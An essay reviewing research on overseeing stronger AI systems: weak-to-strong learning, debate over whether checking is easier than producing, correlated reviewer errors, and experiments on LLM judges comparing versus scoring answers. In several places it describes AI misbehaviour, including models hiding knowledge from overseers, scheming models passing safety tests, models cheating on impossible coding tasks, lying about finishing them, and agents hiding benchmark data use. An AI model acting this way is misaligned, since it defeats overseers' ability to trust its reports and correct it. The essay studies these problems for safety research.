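*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the teacher may only need to supply a difference in quality between two answers, even when neither is better than what the student can already write. Flaws that the answers share cancel out in the comparison, and the remaining difference gives the student a direction for improvement. But the student may also learn any other consistent difference between the answers, such as length if the better one is usually longer.

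The weak critic's advice in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* can be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case. The method still needs true labels, because the researchers train only on criticisms that lead to an answer they know to be correct.

The teacher could also label only the cases it is sure of. Ansh thinks this might work even when the model is more capable than the labeller, and *Trust Functions* (2026) also argues for trusting weak labels selectively. The film reviews show how such labels can spread to the remaining cases. But a confident teacher can still be wrong. The length teacher, for example, would presumably be most confident when one answer was much longer than the other.

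The cases a weak supervisor is sure about also tend to be easy. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Which idea the student has picked up

Suppose people label statements as true or false. A student could learn to recognise true statements, or it could learn to recognise statements that people would call true. The two give the same answers except where the labellers are wrong, and there the second fits the labels better, just as the length rule did. Burns and colleagues list among their assumptions that a future model will have a natural concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood what the model does. The view depends heavily on this assumption, which needs to be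 checked.

Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot always show whether a student has improved on its teacher. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, teachers and trained students, but different true labels. A student's squared error is higher than its teacher's in the first world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the second (8.25 against 11.25). The student drops the same component of the teacher's labels in both worlds, but that component is correct in the first and wrong in the second. Without true labels, any method of telling whether the student improved will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

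A few true labels can be enough to choose between teachers. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on how complex the student's representation is. Their results cover only students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes a fully fine-tuned language model. On tasks beyond every expert, there may be nobody to provide even a few true labels.

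Burns and colleagues suggest evaluating the student with measures that need no true labels, such as whether its answers are consistent with one another. A consistency check would catch a student that contradicts itself, but it would miss one that always picks the longer answer, because that rule is consistent.

Ansh would take labels from a different field, one where the work is difficult but people can judge it well, perhaps the design of secure cryptography. Developers could train a model on that work and hope that what it learns carries over to alignment research. He expects this to be easier than training on labels that people cannot get right. Someone would still have to show that the model applied the same standard of good work to alignment research.

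A model might also understand exactly what its overseers want and deliberately hide what it knows. Burns and colleagues assume that models that have just finished pretraining do not do this. Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a model that hid its knowledge, though he doesn't think this rules out the approach.

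## The view that a new question moves the difficulty instead of removing it

Both views described so far hold that an overseer can work without fully judging each answer. Their critics think someone still has to make that judgment, and that a new question only moves it to another part of the process. For example, a judge who no longer grades a whole proof may have to decide which steps are worth checking, or how much ten partial checks establish together.

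### Writing a program that halts

People who believe that checking is generally easier than producing often have problems in NP in mind. John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this reasoning is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so these problems show at most that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy.

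His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish instead of running forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but deciding whether a given program halts can be far harder. For example, a program could search through every proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. To know whether it halts, a judge has to know whether the axioms are consistent, and watching the program run for a year would not settle that.

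Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If one existed, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

Several readers replied that the comparison is unfair, because the writer needs only one program while the judge has to handle any program. Most simple programs that halt are also easy to recognise as halting, since a program without loops or recursion always finishes. These points are correct, but an overseer is in a similar position to the judge, because the generator chooses what to submit and the overseer has to evaluate whatever it is given. Wentworth thinks this matters most when the generator is an adversary looking for cases the judge gets wrong.

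A cooperative generator can often help by supplying a certificate. One reader mentions semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but a judge would have to factor the product to check it unless the generator also supplied the primes. As another reader complained, the halting example leaves this option out because the generator never has to support its claim that the program halts.

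### Not knowing what to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to their differing views on how easy verification is. He expects that if he studied almost any object in his house closely, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought it. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle without thinking about it, and when his neck hurts later, he has trouble working out why. Because buyers overlook these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

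Wentworth expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way. He compares it to paying a contractor for a large piece of code. The customer wants to know whether the code does what she wants and whether it has security holes. Software can prove both in principle, but stating precisely what she wants may take as much work as writing the code. The mathematicians who used Lean had an advantage because their field already had precise statements of the theorems.

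Sometimes even the outcome doesn't help in judging one person's work. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and the product fails at launch, the person who made one connector may never learn whether it caused the failure.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim from Christiano's. Shah argued that flaws no buyer notices in a fridge count against Christiano only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, objected that some properties being hard to verify doesn't mean that most of the important ones are. He also thinks Wentworth misdescribes Christiano, who considers it difficult to verify that a job candidate is any good.

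Shah is right that checking is easier than producing, but an overseer also has to check reliably. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of designing a safe system and a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting the flaw in an unsafe one would find checking much easier than producing, but would still miss almost every flaw.

Wentworth's answer to Xu is narrower and harder to dismiss than his claim about household goods. He says people cannot safely outsource a system's alignment if even one property is both necessary for their survival and hard to verify. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI. Xu replies that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can verify. Finding those would be evidence about how often a training process produces deceptive models, and developers could then change the process or stop.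 This helps only if detectable kinds of deception tend to accompany undetectable ones.

### Sending the work back

Christiano's main reply to the halting example is that an overseer can refuse anything unclear. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall, they would need special equipment to measure it, but they can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a judge who receives the program that searches for contradictions in arithmetic can say "try again" until they get a program that obviously halts.

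This changes the judge's question from whether the work is good to whether it is clearly good. Some organisations apply the same idea in advance. As one of Wentworth's readers points out, most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler format instead, in which users can do less damage.

Refusing answers that the judge cannot confirm works less well when the judge can recognise less good work. Suppose that 1% of a generator's answers are sound and the judge can confirm them, that the rest are flawed, and that the judge mistakes 1% of the flawed answers for sound ones. The judge then accepts about one answer in 50, and about half of the accepted answers are flawed. If the generator never produces an answer that the judge can confirm, every answer the judge accepts is a mistake.

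Asking again therefore protects a judge only when it knows it doesn't understand an answer. An adversary would search for answers that the judge wrongly believes it understands.

Christiano replies that other AI systems can search too, and that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were pointed out. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, so the lack of known ones is weak evidence. He also takes the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly identified a mistake in the other's case. But juries could be unreliable for other reasons, such as misunderstanding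 the legal standard.

The test Christiano proposed to settle the matter would provide better evidence than either example. Researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields where they can establish the truth independently. In software security, for example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the program. But as another reader objected, even when a critic finds real flaws, the judge still cannot confirm that none remain.

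Refusal is also a problem when a developer needs an answer. Bowkis and colleagues think that methods for aligning a superintelligence may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. A judge who sent back every such argument would never approve a bad one, but might never get a solution either. A developer with competitors close behind would then be under pressure to lower the standard for approval.

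### Mistakes that reviewers share

Bowkis and colleagues argue that difficult judgments of this kind are central to alignment research, even if the AI agents doing the research do not intend to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers would use this assessment to decide whether to deploy the model.

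Crisp and fuzzy tasks differ by degree, and a task that looks crisp can contain fuzzy parts. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. When people systematically misjudge a fuzzy task, adding reviewers does not cancel the error. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, believed on little evidence that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, so a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

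Physics recovered because later experiments and theory forced physicists to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company training a trading system can test it with virtual money, then real money, and learn from each stage. The direct test of a superintelligence's alignment is to release it, which could be catastrophic if it fails. Researchers therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the superintelligence.

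Training on human approval can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 coding errors and 100 errors of interpretation, and reviewers catch 90 of the coding errors but only 10 of the others. Training penalises the errors that reviewers catch, so the agent learns to avoid coding errors much faster than errors of interpretation. If the coding errors fall to 10 and the errors of interpretation to 95, reviewers will find about 19 errors instead of 100, although 105 of the original 200 remain. Human researchers also try to satisfy reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI agents to be stronger.

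Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes similar overselling in ordinary use, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These reports show that models misrepresent their work on hard tasks, but people detected the problem, so the reports are not direct evidence of errors that reviewers miss.

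### Ten papers and one assumption

Decomposition is a natural way to handle a fuzzy question, but some of the smaller questions it produces are fuzzy too. For instance, someone assessing the next model has to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to it. Experts may disagree, and a mistake could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

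People who hold this view grant that decomposition is still useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Even a judge who gets every part right still has to combine the answers.

In their main example of how this can fail, an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the persona selection model, a theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned from human writing. If that theory is wrong, the ten papers may all be wrong.

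An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming and an 80% chance that the shared assumption is true. If the assumption is true, an honest model always passes the test in each paper, while a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the assumption is false, every model passes every test.

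A scheming model then passes any single test with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. It passes all ten with probability 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2, or about 0.2, because a false assumption lets it pass every test. A reader who treats the papers as independent will instead calculate 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. If L is the probability that a scheming model passes all the tests, a model that has passed them is scheming with probability L/(1 + L).

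| Number of papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if the reader assumes independence | Correct chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16.7% |

The reader has weighed each paper correctly but underestimates the final risk by a factor of nearly 30. Another hundred papers of the same kind would hardly change the correct figure, because none would test the assumption.

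A reader who knew about the shared assumption could allow for it, so connections that nobody has noticed are more dangerous. Agents with the same weights and training data may have the same blind spots, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in one field tend to use the same methods. Comparing papers two at a time might not reveal these connections. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

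An agent could pick out a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts use Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. This should help with known connections, but analysts can't map a connection that nobody has thought of.

### Working on what can be scored

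One response is to give agents only problems on which a score can replace human judgment. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the warning from Bowkis and colleagues and limits its agents to failures that public benchmarks already measure. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified methods that made the model significantly less capable.

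A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several benchmarks so that failing to improve on even one of them gave a method a total of zero. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). In all ten cases, the best method also improved the result on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

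This is good evidence that agents can do useful safety research when the score is a reasonable guide. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, people still have to choose or build the benchmarks. People also have to decide whether a model that deceives less on a benchmark will deceive less in use. A language model grades the answers on some of the benchmarks, so the scoring also involves judgment. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. In some of the excluded runs, the agent had tried to hide its use of benchmark data.

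Leike admits in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. He still thinks that alignment increasingly looks solvable. One reason is that, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, simple additions to the training data of Anthropic's models almost eliminated agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions while working as an agent. Another is that people need only an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they can trust, which can then work on aligning a superintelligence.

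Leike also suggests ways to manage without good judgment on fuzzy tasks. Developers could write detailed scoring guides and revise them whenever agents exploit a weakness, or let agents try many ideas and then replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose a result that came from chance or a coding error, but not a false assumption behind every replication. His stronger argument is that alignment researchers can understand human-level work in their own field. They should therefore catch many errors, but not one that most experts in the field share, as physicists once shared a belief in the aether.

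The severity of the remaining problem depends on how much alignment research can be tested with experiments. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number. In what he calls normal science, people test claims with experiments or mathematics, and he puts a lot of alignment research in this group. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can do little to evaluate a claim except think about it, and humanity has a weaker record of reaching agreement there.

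Carlsmith would automate the testable research first and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, agents could run large numbers of experiments on debate, or on how models generalise from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. He is unsure how much more a judge could evaluate with better methods, and finds it hard to see how they would let average online crowd workers evaluate new string theory research.

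## Does a weak judge see more by comparing than by scoring?

The three views differ on whether changing the question makes judging easier. Pairwise comparison is a good first test because an experimenter can show a judge the same answers one at a time and then in pairs, and count its mistakes with each method.

### How noise affects scores and comparisons

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of how people compare things they cannot measure, such as the seriousness of two crimes. Applied to answers, the model assumes that each one has a true quality, but that the judge's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. The judge prefers whichever answer makes the better impression at the time. It picks the better one with probability

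P(correct choice) = Φ(D / s)

D is the true difference in quality, and s is the typical size (standard deviation) of the noise in the judge's impression of that difference. Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Suppose one answer is 0.5 points better than another, and the judge scores them separately with a noise of 1 point each. The two errors combine to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points, so the judge ranks the answers correctly with probability Φ(0.5/1.41), or 64%. If the judge instead compares the answers directly with a noise of 0.7 points, the probability is Φ(0.5/0.7), or 76%.

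Comparing does better here only because we assumed it was less noisy. With a noise of 1.41 it would do no better than scoring, and above that it would do worse. An experimenter therefore has to measure the difference between the two methods for each judge and task.

One reason to expect less noise from comparison is that a judge's strictness drifts from one occasion to the next. This drift affects separate scores but cancels out when the judge reads both answers at once and holds them to the same standard. The noise in the example would fall to 0.7 if drift caused about three quarters of the variance (the squared noise) in each score.

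A judge can also reduce noise by scoring the same answer repeatedly. Averaging four scores for each answer would reduce the combined noise to about 0.7, but takes eight calls to the judge instead of one. Averaging also does not remove errors that the judge makes every time.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, is similar. Conveniently, its odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A should beat C six times for every loss, or 86% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 87%. Both models can therefore rank many answers without comparing every pair. They fit badly if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of quality scores could produce that pattern.

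### Grading two answers side by side

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test with judges that were actually weaker. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5 wrote pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, and people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone. Eight language models then graded the answers on the same scale, either one at a time or with both answers in view. The researchers inferred each judge's preference from its two grades, without asking which answer was better, and counted how often it matched the human result of a win, a loss or a tie.

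| Judge | Correct when grading one at a time | Correct when grading side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% |

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far smaller and weaker than the models whose answers they graded, gained about 17 and 11 points. GPT-4.1 gained about 18, so there is no sign that weak judges benefit more than strong ones. Even the best judge was right only 59% of the time.

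The judges' grades also moved closer to the human ones. The judges didn't have to choose a winner, so the improvement must have come from having something to compare each answer with. An ungraded second answer helped the judges order the pairs much more than three graded examples did. However, people could rate these answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that comparison helps with work beyond human ability.

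In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) used problems with known answers, but each model judged its own work, so the judge was as strong as the generator. The model wrote 16 solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and then selected one. When scoring, it rated each solution from 1 to 10 and selected the one with the highest score. When comparing, it rated two solutions at a time on the same scale and selected the one with the best record across the comparisons.

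Comparison raised the share of problems solved on the CodeContests programming benchmark from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Extra computation doesn't fully explain the advantage, because with the same 64 calls to divide between writing and judging, Qwen solved about 45% of programming problems by comparing and 33% by scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 33.3% of real software bugs when it chose among eight of its own attempts by comparing them, and 28.3% when it scored them. Always taking the first attempt would have fixed 26.3%.

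On some problems, the judge gave nearly every solution a high score. In one case, only 4 of the 16 solutions were correct, but the judge gave 12 a score of 10 and selected one that was too slow on large inputs. When it compared the solutions in pairs, it selected one with a faster method.

### Pairs that scores cannot separate

When a judge gives several answers the same score, it has to choose among them at random, so it can miss the best one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) illustrates this with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that scores all four the same will get an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. The paper uses this example to explain a problem found in a much larger experiment, where GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two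 thirds of the pairs it could have separated ended in a tie.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with the option of calling a tie. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference ratings favoured one answer. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. It was right 66.3% of the time when the reference ratings were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. GPT-5 was stronger than the Llama models that wrote the answers, so the experiment shows that a capable judge can detect differences that its separate scores miss, but not that a weak judge can do the same.

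The advantage disappeared when Landesberg tested judges on choosing one answer from four. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible gain over random choice when it scored the four answers, but only 12.3% when it compared all six pairs. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing, and comparing used about twice as much text. GPT-4.1-mini was not clearly weaker than the models it judged.

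These results conflict with those of Singh and colleagues. The samples were small (100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5), and GPT-5's scores did far better here than in the main experiment, where they achieved 21%, so the two settings may not be comparable. Singh and colleagues also gave more weight to clear wins, which could matter when there are several answers to rank. A developer who plans to choose from four answers should test the judge on sets of four, because a gain on single pairs may not carry over.

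### Older judges and newer models

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) comes closer to overseeing a stronger model. It tests whether a judge can tell how capable a new model is after that model has solved every problem in a test. Judges from one half-year assessed models released in the next. The judges read only correct solutions, so they couldn't tell the models apart by their mistakes.

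The experiment compared two ways of predicting how well the new model would do on harder problems:

- In the scoring method, the judge rated the capability behind each solution from 1 to 10. The researchers used older models of known ability to convert the average rating into a prediction.
- In the comparison method, the judge read a solution from the new model and one from an older model, and said which came from the more capable model. The researchers converted its wins and losses into log odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and again used models of known ability to set the scale.

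Across 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26 for comparison and 1.01 for scoring. A baseline that assumed every new model was as capable as the average older one had an error of 1.37. On coding tasks, the error was 0.14 for comparison and 1.41 for scoring.

The judges were often, but not always, weaker than the models they assessed. On coding and cybersecurity, most of the models from early 2026 were more capable than any available judge, while on science only two of the eight were. Coding and cybersecurity were also the two fields where comparison clearly beat the simple average. As the new models moved further ahead of the older ones, the error from scoring grew but the error from comparison did not.

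This is encouraging evidence for weak judges, with some limits. The judges estimated each model's ability from up to 100 of its solutions, which is easier in some ways than deciding whether one difficult answer is right. The comparison method also made many more calls and pulled uncertain estimates towards the average, so some of its advantage may have come from these differences rather than from comparison itself.

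Comparison failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, judges from late 2024 evaluated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The judges greatly underestimated these models' mathematical ability, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other new models. Removing the reasoning from the solutions roughly halved the error. An overseer that has learned what good work looks like from one generation of models may therefore misjudge the next.

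### Forced choices

A judge that must name a winner will do so even when it can hardly tell the answers apart. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times and score each answer 50 times, for each of 29 tasks. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its majority verdict, and on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth did.

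GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair, and the larger GPT-4o had written the other. GPT-4o-mini was therefore judging its own work against a stronger model's. GPT-4.1-mini, a newer model, was not clearly weaker than either of the models that wrote the answers.

Thurstone's model predicts this instability, since a judge that sees no difference should choose each answer half the time. Treating one verdict as strong evidence is risky because a vote for answer A looks the same whether the judge would repeat it 51 times in 100 or 99. It helps to let the judge call a tie, as Landesberg did, or rate both answers, as Singh and colleagues did.

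But most of the verdicts were stable, even though the scores barely differed. The judges may have noticed real differences that their scores didn't reflect, or they may have had a consistent bias. Yagubyan's experiment had no record of which answers were really better, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

### The order of the answers

One common bias is to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well language models compare proposals for AI safety research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose probabilities changed more tended to be less accurate.

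Position bias can be hard to separate from other preferences. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 tasks, and the paper attributes this to the answer's position. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote every answer A, so it may have preferred its own writing.

The usual remedy is to have the judge make every comparison twice, once in each order. In the earlier example, with a difference of 0.5 and a noise of 0.7, a judge that favors whichever answer comes first by 0.5 is right 92% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the noise in the two calls is independent, the two verdicts will agree on half of all pairs, and 92% of these agreed verdicts will be correct.

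If the judge chooses at random on the other half, its overall accuracy is 71%, the same as with a single call that shows the answers in random order. With simple A-or-B verdicts, the second call therefore helps identify which pairs to distrust but doesn't make the judge more accurate overall. If the judge instead reports how much better one answer seems, averaging the two reports cancels the bonus and reduces the noise, and accuracy rises to 84%.

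The number of calls needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the number of answers. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. Getting a stable verdict requires repeating each comparison. Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 repeats, which would mean 1,320 calls for 16 answers. The repeats would make the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more correct.

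Tournaments reduce this cost. A knockout needs only 15 comparisons for 16 answers, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best answer in the first round. Singh and colleagues use a version of the Swiss system, familiar from chess, in which nobody is eliminated:

1. The judge compares each answer with at least a minimum number of others.
2. The program ranks the answers by their share of wins, with larger differences in rating counting for more. A win by 9 to 2 has seven times the weight of a win by 6 to 5.
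3. The judge compares answers that are close together in the ranking, since these comparisons provide the most information.
4. The program updates the ranking and repeats the process until it has used all its calls.

With 48 comparisons among 16 answers, this method solved 76.3% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 72.5% when the pairs were random.

### When comparing makes a bias worse

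Comparing may reduce noise, but it doesn't remove the judge's biases. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.5, but the judge gives the other one a bonus of 0.8 for being longer. The judge then favours the worse answer by 0.3. With the noise levels from the first example, scoring the answers separately still puts the better one ahead 42% of the time, because random errors sometimes overcome the bias. Direct comparison does so only 33% of the time. Landesberg cites earlier work by Jeong and colleagues, which found that comparison amplified language models' biased preferences.

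More agreement between judges is therefore not enough to show that comparison has worked. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two models judge how closely a reply's approach matched a human adviser's. The judges agreed on which of two replies was closer in 88% of cases when they compared each reply directly with the human one, and in 75% when they scored the replies and the human advice separately. The increase could come from less noise or from a bias that both judges share. The judges were also larger than the seven-billion-parameter model that wrote the replies.

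A judge can reach the right verdict without examining the answers closely. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* includes a physics question that an older model and the stronger GLM-5.2 both answered correctly. The judge scored both solutions 6 out of 10 when it read them separately. When it compared them side by side, it correctly identified GLM-5.2 as the more capable model, whichever solution came first, because GLM-5.2 had derived the result and the older model had mostly recalled it. But the judge missed a false statement in GLM-5.2's derivation.

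Asking a judge for its reason as well as its verdict can expose this. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of conversations and plants a single flaw in one conversation in each pair. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn that contains the flaw, and identifies which of seven types of flaw it is. A judge that guessed at random would pick the better conversation half the time, but with five-turn conversations it would get all three right only once in 70 attempts. The 21 judges tested varied widely in ability. Because the flaws were planted, the results don't show how well a weak judge would find a stronger model's own mistakes.

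### When both answers are wrong

If a generator is right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, both answers in a pair will be wrong 64% of the time, and even a judge that always picks the correct answer when there is one will then select a wrong one. More attempts would make it more likely that at least one is correct, but if all 16 are wrong, a tournament will still select one of them.

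This matters a great deal when someone must decide whether to rely on a proof or release a program, but less when developers only need one output to be better than another, as when they train a model on preference pairs from weaker models.

Comparisons can establish a standard if the quality of some items is known. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* did this by including models whose abilities the researchers had already measured. A judge could compare a single answer with others that experts had marked as just good enough. But if no expert can solve the problem, such answers may not exist, and the judge would have to use examples from easier problems and hope that the same standard applies.

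### How often experts agree

Comparison also requires a difference that competent judges can recognise. Baig and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested this on a fuzzy task that matters for automating safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, read the proposals three at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues treated the higher-scoring of two proposals as the one a researcher preferred.

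Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair in only 53% of 370 comparisons. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. After discussion, agreement reached 68% only in the 65 comparisons where the first researcher reported strong confidence. Requiring the two scores to differ by at least two points raised agreement to 83%, but left just 18 comparisons.

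Agreement between two people understates how often each is right. If every pair has a better proposal and the researchers make mistakes independently, 68% agreement means each is right 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time. Shared mistakes would make these estimates too high.

In 17% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would help prevent. Other disagreements were harder to resolve, such as different expectations about whether a technique would work (23%) or different views of how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility (21%), a difference in values that more careful reading would not settle.

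For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. To find enough, they had to include many pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Other researchers' scores matched the chosen label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, which was stronger than the model that wrote the proposals, matched it 60% of the time. Every other model, including older and weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, was within the range expected from guessing.

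Fable 5 was right 58% of the time when it scored the proposals separately, so comparing them gave it almost no advantage. With only 92 pairs, the two-point difference could easily be chance. The separate scores went to two decimal places, which makes ties unlikely and may explain why scoring did relatively well. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. For these judges, knowing which criterion to apply seems to have mattered more than seeing the proposals together.

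## Can a judge check an answer it could not have produced?

Comparing two answers produces a winner even when both are wrong, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular proof needs the judge to verify it. Leike and Christiano expect verifying a proof to be easier than producing it. Researchers test this by measuring the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them.

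The measurement has to allow for luck, because a judge that guesses "correct" or "incorrect" will often be right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract the accuracy that a judge could get by always giving the same verdict:

checking skill = accuracy − max(w, 1 − w)

Here w is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. If 10% are wrong, only accuracy above 90% counts as skill.

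Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) have a model write many answers to each question. They define the gap as the share of questions with at least one correct answer, minus the share for which the judge selects a correct one. A large gap means that the judge often misses correct answers the model has written, so "selection shortfall" is a clearer name.

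It also matters whose answers the judge is checking. A model checking its own work has all the knowledge that went into it, but may fail to recognize its own mistakes. A weaker model checking a stronger one's work may make different mistakes from the stronger model, but it may also lack the knowledge needed to judge the answer. Oversight relies on the weaker model checking the stronger one, so evidence that models can check themselves is only indirectly relevant.

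### How much an acceptance is worth

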